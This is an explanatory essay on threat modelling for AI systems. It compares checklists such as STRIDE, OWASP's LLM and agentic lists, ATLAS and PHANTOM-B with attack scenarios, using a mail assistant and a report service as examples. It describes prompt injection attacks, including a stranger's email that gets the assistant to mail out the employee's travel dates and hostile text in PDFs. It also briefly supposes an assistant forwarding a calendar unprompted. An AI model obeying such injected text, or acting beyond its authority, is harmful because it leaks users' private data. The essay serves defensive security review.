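# Finding threats to AI systems with attack scenarios and with checklists

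## Threats, checklists and attack scenarios

Threat modelling means examining a system's design for ways someone could make it do harm, and deciding what to do about each. Security engineers developed it for ordinary software and now apply it to systems built around language models. A reviewer can either check each part of the system against a list of known threats, or imagine a particular attacker and trace how that attacker could get in and cause harm.

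A hypothetical mail assistant reads an employee's incoming mail, summarises it on request, looks things up in her calendar and sends replies. A reviewer with a checklist reaches the item on personal data and checks whether anyone but the employee can open her calendar. The settings show that the calendar accepts requests only under her login, so he ticks the item. A reviewer with a scenario starts outside the system, with a stranger who wants to know when the employee will be abroad. The stranger sends her a message telling the assistant to look up next month's travel and mail it to a given address. The reviewer then asks whether the stranger, starting with only the employee's email address, could get the dates this way.

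The answer to the second question may be yes even though the tick was correct. The assistant opens the calendar under the employee's login and sends mail, both as intended. Adding a line about hostile text in incoming messages would improve the checklist, but the reviewer would still have to work out how much damage such text could do. That depends on the assistant's access to the calendar and its ability to send mail, which are covered under other lines.

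### The vocabulary

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. An agent is a language model that can act through tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as sending mail or querying a database, that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a request for it. Retrieval means searching a store of documents for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input. Memory is text that the system saves from one session and adds to the input of a later one. Retrieval and memory matter to a security reviewer because they are additional ways for other people's text to reach the model.

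Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. The stranger's sentence is an attempt at this. It can work because the model receives the employee's request and the stranger's message as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words the model should obey and which it should only read.

A threat is something that could go wrong through someone's action, or through the system's own action outside what its owners authorised. For example, a stranger could learn the travel dates, or the assistant could forward the calendar to a client unprompted, with no attacker involved. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat come about. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a paper for Microsoft's own staff, distinguishes the two terms. It describes a vulnerability as "some unfortunate characteristic"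 of the system, and an attack as what an intruder does to exploit it. Its definition of a threat is somewhat wider than the one above because it includes any occurrence with an undesirable effect, even an accident. A control is a measure that prevents, limits or reveals a harmful step, such as the permission check on the calendar, a filter on outgoing mail, or a log.

Reviewers often begin by drawing the system as a data flow diagram, which shows its processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the flows between them. A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, by Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft security specialists, calls trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of the diagram, because trust depends on the purpose. People trust a dentist with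 their teeth but not with their spark plugs, for example. In the mail assistant, one obvious boundary is where outside mail comes in. Another is hard to draw because it runs through the model's input, between the employee's request and the stranger's message.

A checklist is a fixed list of threats or controls that the reviewer checks against the system one by one. A framework is an organised set of threat categories with a rule for applying them to parts of a system. An attack scenario is an ordered account of who attacks, what they want, where they start and what they gain at each step. The attack path is the sequence of components and weaknesses that the scenario passes through, here the incoming mail, the model, the calendar tool and the outgoing mail. Several scenarios can share one path. For example, a competitor who wants clients' names could use the same path as the stranger who wants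 travel dates.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction between a *threat event*, which is a single event or situation that could have undesirable consequences, and a *threat scenario*, which is a set of such events, associated with one or more sources and "partially ordered in time". The order is only partial because some steps can happen in either order. For example, the stranger may open the mailbox that will receive the dates before or after drafting the message, but the assistant has to read the message before it searches the calendar.

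### Where the methods came from

The methods in use today mostly go back to a few papers from around 1999 to 2001, all about ordinary software. STRIDE, the best-known framework, comes from Kohnfelder and Garg's paper. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing (passing for someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (doing something and being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Kohnfelder and Garg listed example attacks for each, mostly with the vulnerability behind them. In one spoofing example, an eavesdropper records a bank customer's exchange with the server and replays it to repeat a debit. The vulnerability is that the server does not check the sequence of messages.

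The six categories were less novel than how Microsoft wanted its product teams to use them. Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, calls the paper revolutionary because it was the first to give structure to the process of finding threats. He contrasts it with a paper on smart cards that he wrote at about the same time with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in which experts thought hard about a problem and reported their conclusions. Readers could learn those conclusions but not how to do the same analysis for another product. By the time of *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008), the company had a procedure for applying the categories to each element of a data flow diagram, and Shostack describes the procedure as usable by non-experts. He had worked on it himself, so this is a practitioner's account of his own tools.

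Attack trees start from the attacker's goal. Engineers had already drawn similar diagrams, called threat trees, but the usual reference is Schneier (1999), *Attack Trees*. His example puts the goal of opening a safe at the root, with four alternatives below it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Alternatives form an OR node, and conditions that must all be met form an AND node. For example, overhearing the combination requires both that somebody is listening and that the owner says it aloud.

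The analyst can then work out the value of each node from its children. If each leaf is marked possible or impossible, an OR node is possible when any child is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If the leaves have costs instead, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum. In Schneier's illustration, whose figures he made up, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack is to hire thugs to threaten that person, which Schneier supposes costs $60,000. The pay rise therefore adds $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack, although it adds $60,000 to the bribe.

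Two other proposals borrowed the use case, which software designers use to describe an ordinary interaction such as withdrawing cash from a machine. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) adapts it to describe harmful interactions. It defines an abuse case as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that results in harm to the system, an actor or someone with a stake in the system. An interaction that only reveals a session key (the temporary secret that protects a conversation between two machines) to someone who should not see it does not count, because nobody has yet used the key to read a message or alter data. It would count if the actor then posted the key on a public website.

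McDermott and Fox also wanted a fuller description of the attacker than use-case designers want of a customer, covering resources, skills and long-term objectives. Their example is a teaching laboratory that students reach over the internet. Its attackers include a "Script Kiddie", who breaks into many systems to show off, and a "Nazgul", whose aims include industrial espionage and war. An insider gets a separate role, so a student who copies another's solution appears as "Malicious Student" even if the same person is also an ordinary user.

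Sindre and Opdahl, working in Norway, developed much the same idea in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. They define a misuse case as a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or a specific stakeholder. *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (Sindre and Opdahl, 2008) dates the first proposal to 2000. Two of their observations apply well to AI systems. They list the preconditions and assumptions of each misuse case in separate fields, and point out that making any of these false prevents that misuse. In their example, a crook obtains the password of a web shop's operator, which requires, among other things, that the shop lets the operator log on over the network. They also warn that an attacker can carry out many threats largely through the system's normal functions, as the stranger does by writing to the mail assistant.

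### Risk as a set of scenarios

What a reviewer should do with a scenario, once written down, is a question that risk analysts had taken up earlier. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, many of whose examples come from nuclear power, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer to the first is a scenario, and the risk is the whole set of answers:

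R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage if it happens. They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because multiplying gives a rare catastrophe the same value as a frequent nuisance. They also defined a hazard as the same set without the probabilities. By that definition, many security reviews present a hazard as a risk, because they describe what an attacker could do but never estimate how likely it is.

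Leaving pᵢ blank is partly excusable because an attacker, unlike a failing pipe, picks the easiest route and switches to another when someone closes it. Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of belief, so estimating it doesn't require a long record of past events. But an estimate for the stranger's attack would still rest on guesses about who is interested in this employee's travel.

They addressed an objection that applies to every security review: the list of possible scenarios is endless, any analysis is finite, and the critic is worried about the scenarios nobody thought of. They added a category for everything else, sₙ₊₁, where n is the number of listed scenarios, and asked what probability to assign it. Nothing in that category has happened yet, or it would be on the list, and this is always available as evidence. It may be strong evidence for a reactor design with decades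 of operation, but it is very weak evidence for a mail assistant in its third month.

The triplets make the difference between the two ways of reviewing precise. A completed checklist is a set of statements c₁, …, cₘ, each about a part of the system or a flow between parts. Each statement is true or false by itself, so the reviewer can check them in any order. A scenario is a sequence of steps a₁, …, aₖ, in which each step needs certain conditions and creates new ones. The sequence is possible if the attacker's starting position meets the needs of a₁, the situation after each step meets the needs of the next, and the final situation contains the harm. Even when every statement on a checklist is true, the checklist rules out a scenario only if at least one statement contradicts something that a step needs. For example, "Only the employee's login opens the calendar" doesn't contradict anything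 in the stranger's plan, because the plan uses that login.

Hernan and colleagues concede that a team using their method can deal with every threat to every component and argue that the system is secure, but cannot prove it. Nobody could yet show, they write, that parts that are each immune to spoofing stay immune when joined. Attack scenarios can also miss threats. A reviewer who shows that the attack through the stranger's message fails has tested only that sequence, and every colleague in the building may still be able to open the calendar directly.

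### A difference of degree

A scenario with a single step hardly differs from a line on a checklist. An attack tree falls between a scenario and a checklist, because an AND node shows that the attacker needs both things but not which comes first. Kohnfelder and Garg knew when they listed their six threat categories that some attacks have several steps, in which "one minor break-in leads to another".

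In practice, each kind of work helps with the other. Hernan and colleagues describe a review of an invented system that collects sales figures. After the reviewers had gone through its data flows and thought about tampering, they turned to a prepared list of questions. The first was whether the data flow had any defence against replay, such as time stamps or counters, which nobody had considered. The question led them to a scenario in which two salesmen are competing for a trip to Hawaii and one submits the same sales twice. Schneier's article describes the reverse, where a finished attack tree goes into a library and the next analyst can use it without repeating the thinking.

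Checklists and attack scenarios do call for different habits of mind, though. Hernan and colleagues note that one threat can bring about another, but they advise reviewers not to get too caught up in tracking all the follow-up consequences. That is sensible advice for someone using a checklist who still has forty elements to check, but a person writing a scenario has to track those consequences.

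Even a checklist is written with some situation in mind. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes organisations that train their own language model, those that run someone else's, and those that call one over the internet, and says that much guidance on AI risk is unclear about which situation it addresses. If the mail assistant calls a model over the internet, every summary the employee asks for sends the text of her mail to another company, and a checklist written by people who train models may not mention this.

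## Describing the system and applying a checklist or framework

A reviewer with a checklist cannot check a component that is missing from the diagram of the system, so the diagram comes first. The mail assistant is too small to show how much work drawing one takes. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, real system that a small or medium-sized company supplied for the study. The system reads e-mails from customers and produces market reports tailored to each customer.

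### What to draw

The system processes e-mail, generates reports, registers customers and displays dashboards. Microsoft's Power Platform runs the workflow and manages the customer data. Language models on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service do part of the reading and writing, and Power BI, a charting product, displays the results. The data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities (outside parties).

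The paper is inconsistent about how many of the ten processes use a language model. It counts three "LLM-assisted components" when describing the architecture but then analyses four "GenAI-aided processes". P1 processes PDF attachments, P2 processes validated e-mails, P3 writes the customer reports, and P4 prepares customer records for those reports. The count of four is the better guide because each of these processes has named inputs and outputs.

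Hernan and colleagues, whose Microsoft article on STRIDE came up earlier, give some rules for spotting a bad diagram. Their first sketch of the system for collecting sales figures included a database that received data but that nobody read, because the customer had never mentioned reading it. They therefore advise showing both a writer and a reader for every data store. Data also needs a process to move it, since it can't pass straight from a user's head to a disk. Anything beyond a trust boundary should appear only as an outside party, because an attacker there doesn't have to use the software the designers had in mind.

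They also allow the reviewer to merge similar elements that use the same technology inside the same boundary. This rule needs care with language models. P1 and P4 may well call the same model through the same service, so they would qualify for merging on a drawing of the company's servers. But P1 reads files that customers wrote and P4 reads the company's own records, and a merged circle would hide that difference.

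Opinions differ on whether AI systems need new symbols. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) says that ordinary data flow diagrams can show language models and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to a model through a common protocol) without any extension. ThreatFinderAI, one of the methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried, adds symbols for prompts and pre-trained models. Ordinary symbols are enough to record what a reviewer needs, but a reviewer who sees a circle labelled "report generation" may not think to ask what is in its prompt. A reviewer who keeps the ordinary symbols should write notes beside each process that contains a model.

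The first note lists everything that enters the prompt and who can write each piece. For P1, that includes the attachment, which any customer can write. For P4, it includes the customer records, and the reviewer should check whether customers typed any of those fields when they registered. The prompt also contains text that users never see, such as the developers' instructions and the descriptions of available tools. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, calls this text "hidden context". According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, developers should assume that outsiders can discover it and keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

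The second note covers what the process can do and whose permissions it uses. The mail assistant worked under the employee's login, but the report service may have no customer logged in when an e-mail starts the workflow. The platform may therefore well act under its own account, which may be able to open every customer's records. The diagram shows "authorization data" flowing into P3. The reviewer needs to know whether ordinary code checks this data before fetching any records or the model only reads it as part of the prompt. If the model only reads it, the company has no control that enforces the access limits. SC Media reports that OWASP warns against relying on hidden context alone for authorisation.

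A third note records what information the system keeps after a task ends. If text from one e-mail goes into memory or a customer record, the model may read it again next month while writing a different report. The diagram will show the arrows into and out of the store, but a reader who looks at them separately may not notice that they carry the same text. The reviewer should also write down where the output goes and whether a person or a program checks it on the way.

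### Starting from flows or from assets

The procedure so far follows the data. A reviewer can also start from the assets and ask how each could fail. Assets are whatever is worth protecting or attacking, such as the customer records, the reports, the prompts and the model. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe such a method by Mauri and Damiani. It defines how each asset in data collection, training and deployment can fail, and derives the threats from the security property that the failure would violate. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (2025), a thesis from the University of Tartu, draws on 45 academic and other sources to list 13 classes of attack with 24 variants. It links these to the assets they affect, to security requirements and to countermeasures.

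Starting from data flows makes it easy to see where outside text enters the system and to count what remains to be checked. But the diagram usually shows the system only while it runs. The report service's model was trained before the company got it, on data that nobody there had seen, and no arrow in the diagram shows this. An asset list that includes "the model" at least gives a reviewer a reason to ask where the model came from.

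An asset list has its own weakness, because somebody has to decide in advance what is valuable. Hernan and colleagues warn reviewers not to relax just because they can't imagine why anyone would want their data. An attacker may also want things that nobody thinks of as assets, such as the ability to send mail from the company's address.

The two starting points combine easily. In an older OWASP guide, the reviewer identifies the entry points, the assets and the access rights of outsiders, then uses all three to draw the data flow diagram. For an AI system, it makes sense to finish by checking the diagram for each asset and listing separately any that have no place on it, such as the model's training history.

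### STRIDE on each element

Once the diagram is done, the reviewer can apply STRIDE's six categories to it. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling*, a developer describes teams' first approach as ad hoc. They held a big meeting and went through each piece of the diagram, asking what the spoofing threat was, then the tampering threat, and so on. The teams then noticed that some categories apply only to some kinds of element. For example, a data store runs at no privilege level, so nobody can elevate its privileges. The teams called the resulting procedure STRIDE per element.

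Hernan and colleagues give the usual assignment of threats to elements. Applied to the report service, it produces 166 questions:

| Element | Number in the system | Threats to consider | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 10 | All six | 60 |
| Data store | 7 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 21 |
| Data flow | 27 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 81 |
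| External entity | 2 | Spoofing, repudiation | 4 |
| Total | 46 | | 166 |

Microsoft's pages differ slightly on which threats apply to data stores. The developer's account adds repudiation, because an attacker may flood a log so that he can later deny what he did. That makes four questions per store and 173 in total. The seven extra questions are worth asking if a system's logs are the only evidence of what a model did.

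The total also depends on how the diagram divides the system. Splitting one process into two adds at least six questions, and merging the four model processes into one would remove eighteen without making the service any safer. So a reviewer who reports "all 166 considered" should attach the diagram.

For the flow that carries attachments into P1, the questions are whether someone could alter a PDF on its way in, read it, or block or flood the flow. For P1 itself, could another program impersonate it and collect the attachments? Could someone change its code or its instructions? Could a customer deny having sent a file, with no record to prove otherwise? Could P1 reveal data it holds? Could an enormous PDF keep it busy for an hour? Could a sender get P1 to do something the sender has no right to do?

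Prompt injection fits best under elevation of privilege. Asking whether data was tampered with in the flow won't reveal it, because a PDF containing hostile instructions arrives exactly as its sender wrote it. Asking about elevation of privilege will reveal it only if the reviewer already knows that text can steer a model. Otherwise, the reviewer will think about stolen passwords and administrator rights and find nothing wrong.

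Many of the 166 answers will be short. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* says that every data flow is at risk of the same three threats, though a team may not care about them all. Hernan and colleagues say that a theorist would skip a flow that lies wholly inside a trust boundary, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They recommend spending less effort on such a flow than on one from the internet, and checking the assumption behind the boundary. In their example, the drawing seemed to put the database on the same machine as the program that filled it, though perhaps nobody had decided that yet.

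Only about a third of the questions concern the parts with a language model. Of these, 24 are about the four model processes, and at most 33 are about the eleven inputs and outputs that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues list for those processes. The other hundred or so are about ordinary software, and a review of "the AI" that skips them may miss an open customer database.

### Lists made for AI systems

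STRIDE predates language models, and several organisations have published lists that cover what it leaves out. The most widely used are probably OWASP's. The third version of OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models came out in August 2026. The table lists the categories from that version in order, each with a question one might ask about the report service.

| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | A question for the report service |
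|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Could text in an e-mail, PDF or customer record change what a model does? |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Could a report contain data that its reader has no right to see? |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Can any model process do more than its job needs? |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Who made the model and the libraries around it, and could someone have altered them? |
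| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Could someone plant data that skews later reports? |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Could one sender cheaply run up a large bill or exhaust the service? |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | What happens if a report is wrong and someone acts on it? |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | Would it do harm if a customer read the prompts? |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Does a search index mix different customers' documents? |
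| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Does any program run or display a model's output unchecked? |

"Vector and embedding" refers to the numerical form in which many retrieval systems store text so that they can search it by meaning.

OWASP's 2026 ranking of LLM risks combines a vote among practitioners with, for the first time, incident records. The vote counts for three quarters and the incidents for one quarter, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by the security vendor Invicti. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach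 a public database.

That may be right, but the count could also be low because the databases are a poor place to look. They mostly record defects in products, and a company whose assistant obeyed a hostile e-mail has little reason to report it. Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking low in the vote and high in the incidents. Neither ranking is much of a guide to one particular service, so a reviewer should use the categories but decide their order for that service.

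OWASP has a separate list for agents, and says that more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to it (OWASP, 2025). According to Invicti, the first list covers a model that is a component of an application, and the second covers a model that acts, with tools to call and memory between sessions. The ten categories in the agent list are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) give most of these names.

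The second list covers who is acting and on whose behalf. If the report service only passes text through a model at fixed points in a workflow, the first list covers most of it. If a model chooses which records to fetch, or passes work to another model, the reviewer needs both lists. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call the model parts "LLM agent processes". That is reason enough to start with both lists and drop what doesn't apply.

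MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a much larger catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is organised by *tactics* (an attacker's aims at different stages) and *techniques* (ways of achieving them). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies in the November 2025 version, and mentions a further update in February 2026. Checking every technique against each of the report service's 46 elements would mean 3,864 combinations, so ATLAS makes a poor checklist.

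The MITRE ATLAS catalogue works better for someone who already suspects a threat and wants to know how attackers have carried it out before. In September 2025 MITRE added a grade for the evidence behind each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades help a reviewer judge whether a threat has been shown only in research. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) reports that MITRE has also begun to write code that carries out some attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a note by the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes the catalogue as useful mainly as a shared vocabulary, because its teams found that without one people overlook risks or reduce them to ticking boxes.

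MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the ecosystem in which agents interact with each other and their users. The reviewer asks what can go wrong in each layer, and then what can pass from one layer to another. The second question is more useful because a plain checklist doesn't cover it. MAESTRO suits a large multi-agent system in which different teams are responsible for different layers. In the report service, most of the layers belong to Microsoft, so the company could do little with the answers except raise them with its supplier.

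PHANTOM-B, which Shostack's consulting firm published in July 2026, is at the other extreme and was designed to fit on a wallet card. The letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. It is meant for people who call a model, whether on their own machines or a provider's, and leaves out controls and threats that matter only to people who train models. Shostack wants reviewers to use the eight terms to help them find specific threats, and says a threat found this way may not fit neatly under any of them.

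For the report service, the team would use "over-reliance" to ask what decisions the model makes and what it controls. Under "non-explainability", they would ask whether anyone would have to justify a report, and to whom. OWASP's lists have no category for that, although a customer who has paid for market analysis may well want a justification. PHANTOM-B applies only to the parts of the system with a model, and Shostack expects the team to use STRIDE or something like it for the whole system. If the team used the card alone, only "missing security engineering" would remind them of the hundred or so ordinary questions.

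### Three methods on the report service

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted to know how well published methods find the threats specific to generative AI. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in June 2025 and found 337 candidates, which they narrowed to 137 and then to 8. They chose three methods aimed at generative AI and applied them to the four model processes and the data flowing in and out. The eight did not include MAESTRO or PHANTOM-B, and PHANTOM-B did not yet exist.

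The first method, by Gülen and colleagues, is a framework for AI that companies offer as a service. It sorts assets into groups such as data, model, environment and process, and gives a STRIDE-based list of threats for each. The second, ADMIn, by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI, by von der Assen and colleagues, is the only one with its own software. The analyst marks the AI assets on a diagram, and the software helps find threats using ATLAS and the AI Exchange, another OWASP resource.

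The researchers then matched what each method found to the categories of OWASP's 2025 list. They set aside vector and embedding weaknesses as not applicable to this system, which left nine:

| OWASP category (2025) | Gülen and colleagues | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | – | All four processes | All four processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All four processes | Three outgoing flows | All four processes, three outgoing flows |
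| Data and model poisoning | All four processes, all incoming flows | All four processes, all incoming flows | All incoming flows, three outgoing flows |
| Unbounded consumption | P1, P3 | P1, P3 | P1, P3 |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | – | – | – |

The first method covered three of the nine categories, and the other two covered four each. The first missed prompt injection, which is a serious failing when the system reads strangers' PDFs. According to the paper, ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support. It flagged more places than ADMIn, 21 against 18, but did not find more kinds of threat.

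ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI both cover disclosure of sensitive information, and both flag the metadata of attachments as a flow that could disclose it. Neither flags the outgoing flow of pre-processed customer records from P4, although that flow looks more sensitive. A reviewer who knew only that a method covers disclosure would not notice this omission.

The five empty categories are the more important result. The paper attributes the supply chain gap partly to notation, since none of the methods had a way to draw third-party machine learning libraries or container images (software packaged with everything it needs to run). Excessive agency is hard to find because the reviewer has to compare what a process is allowed to do with what its job requires, and a data flow diagram doesn't show what the job requires. This gap matters more now than when the researchers chose their yardstick, because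 excessive agency has since risen from sixth to third place on OWASP's list.

The matching method may explain some of the empty categories. The researchers assigned a category only when the match was clear, so they would not have counted a vaguely worded threat that touches on excessive agency. They acknowledge that their interpretation may have influenced the result.

A more basic limit is that the study scores each method's list of threats against another list, OWASP's ten categories. A method whose designers had copied out those categories would have scored nine out of nine without anyone looking at the report service, while finding a real vulnerability outside the ten would not have raised a method's score. Nobody had an independent record of what was wrong with the system, so the study can't show how many of the threats were real or how many real ones all three methods missed. The researchers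 also call traditional methods such as STRIDE insufficient for these risks in the abstract, but they did not run plain STRIDE as a comparison.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven criteria, including effort and whether the method surfaced threats they would otherwise have missed. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour around the system, and the paper notes that this agrees with the finding on excessive agency. That support is weakened because the developers had read a report containing the coverage results before rating the methods. They also hadn't applied the methods themselves, so their effort ratings are guesses.

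Their comments are more informative than their scores. They named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable threats. One said the team would not have caught data leakage through cloud services without help. To adopt such a method, they said they would want templates such as checklists, a short training session, and integration with their existing task tracker.

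### Why teams use lists, and a complaint about long ones

The developers asked for much the same thing that Microsoft had found its own staff needed in training. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) says that trainers used to ask people to brainstorm threats from a diagram, and that this works much better with some structure, though it reports no measurements. Hernan and colleagues explain that without a method, a review is limited by what people know and what they happen to remember that day. They say the reviewer has to think like all attackers at once, which nobody can do unaided.

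A list also makes a review repeatable. If the company adds an eleventh process to the report service, the team has six new questions to answer for the process and three for each new flow, and it can leave most of the old answers alone. Two reviewers with the same diagram will ask the same questions, though they may answer them differently. An auditor can see which of the 166 cells are blank, whereas gaps are hard to spot in notes from a brainstorming session. But a filled cell shows only that someone wrote an answer, so the auditor still has to pick some cells and ask what the reviewer looked at.

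Shostack + Associates, a consulting firm, argues that the existing catalogues take more work than their results justify. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy lists three complaints from the firm's work with clients: the catalogues require a lot of training, they repeat threats that standard security engineering already covers, and some of their findings are academic or impossible to act on. Engineers who spend an afternoon rediscovering what they knew from STRIDE lose interest in continuing. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a report on a conference talk, repeats the complaint and names the catalogues, including OWASP's and ATLAS.

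The firm makes this complaint while offering PHANTOM-B as the remedy. The framework is free, but the firm also sells training, and Dandy's article advertises Shostack's new book. In a table in its white paper, the firm compares PHANTOM-B with its rivals and rates only PHANTOM-B as low effort both to learn and to use. It rates MAESTRO "very high" on effort to learn and "high" on effort to use, but marks its detail and the distinctiveness of its threats as "not evaluated". MAESTRO gets the "very high" rating partly because it doesn't follow the four-question framework, which Shostack himself promotes. The firm says it developed PHANTOM-B on its own projects and then with large cloud companies, banks and other clients, but gives no figures on what those clients found.

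The complaint about length and repetition is still plausible. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security company's summary, says the document grew from 46 pages to 122 in one edition, and denial of service on P1 appears under both STRIDE and unbounded consumption. But much of the extra length in a catalogue is detail that someone will eventually need. The white paper itself rates PHANTOM-B "low" on detail, and a developer who has just learned from a wallet card that prompt injection exists will next want to know what to do about it. A short list suits a first meeting with people who have never reviewed a system with a model in it, but the longer document is more useful when someone has to decide whether P3 may read the whole customer table.

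A list can also be short because its makers left out attacks that become possible only after an earlier one succeeds. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Trees* (2014), an appendix of attack trees for each combination of STRIDE threat and element, covers only what it calls first-order threats. For example, an attacker who gains full control of a machine can then tamper with any file on it. The trees omit this because including such follow-on actions would lead to "a maze of twisty little trees, all alike".

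## Walking an attack scenario through the system

An attack scenario consists largely of the follow-on actions that Shostack's threat trees leave out. A reviewer can afford to trace them because he follows one attacker from one starting point towards one harm, and leaves every other route for another scenario. The procedure is:

1. Choose an attacker and write down what they can already do.
2. Name the harm.
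3. Choose an entry point, where something the attacker controls gets into the system.
4. Take one step, meaning a single action by the attacker or by a component.
5. Ask what the attacker now holds, what the next component assumes about what it receives, which control should stop the step, and what would reveal it.
6. If that control might fail, branch. On one branch it fails and the attacker goes on. On the other it works, and the attacker has to find a way round it.
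7. Go back to 4 until every branch ends at the harm or at a control that somebody has shown to hold.

### Attacker, harm and entry point

The most useful facts about an attacker are which inputs they can write, which outputs they can read, which accounts they hold and what they know about the design. A customer of the report service, for example, can send PDFs and read his own reports, but can't see the prompts or anyone else's records. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) would call him a black-box attacker, who can use the service and observe its output but has no access to the model, its training data or the code. A former developer would know part of the design, which makes him a grey-box attacker, so his scenario would start from a different position even if he had the same goal.

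Security writers disagree about how much attention the attacker's motives deserve. Shostack + Friends' *Modeling Attackers and Their Motives* (2014) argues that even "sophisticated" attackers mostly get in through phishing, and that an organisation that can't reliably prevent, detect and respond to phishing has more useful work to do than studying motives. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* says that starting from the attacker works better against a foreign army with a known doctrine and slow weapons programmes than against a loose group of anonymous hackers. Schneier, however, holds that the attacker's character determines which attacks matter. Organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students will rarely try bribery or blackmail.

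To walk a scenario through the system, the reviewer needs to know only what the attacker can do, because that determines which steps are possible. Motive matters earlier, when the reviewer chooses which harms are worth a scenario and estimates how much effort the attacker would put in. Two reviewers can disagree about why a customer would attack the report service and still agree that the customer can send it a PDF.

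The harm should be specific enough that two people looking at the outcome would agree whether it had happened. "A customer receives a report based on another customer's confidential figures" meets that test, but "the model is compromised" is too vague. McDermott and Fox's rule is that revealing a session key does no harm until somebody uses it. By the same rule, a scenario needs at least one more step if its only harm is that the attacker can now read a table.

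To choose an entry point, the reviewer can return to the notes beside each process on the diagram, which list everything that enters a prompt and who can write it. Any input that an outsider can write is a candidate. It makes sense to start with the one that requires the least from the attacker, which for the report service is the e-mail attachment.

### Taking a step

A step should be small enough for a single control to stop it. If its description needs the words "and then", it is probably two steps. For example, "The customer's text gets from his PDF into somebody else's report" covers several components, and a reviewer who writes it as one step has no place to record that one of those components discards the text.

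A step in an attack may give the attacker a password or a file, as in ordinary software. In a system with language models, the step often only puts the attacker's text where another process will read it. The reviewer should record this as a gain, even if the attacker cannot see the text there or know that it arrived, because the next step depends on it.

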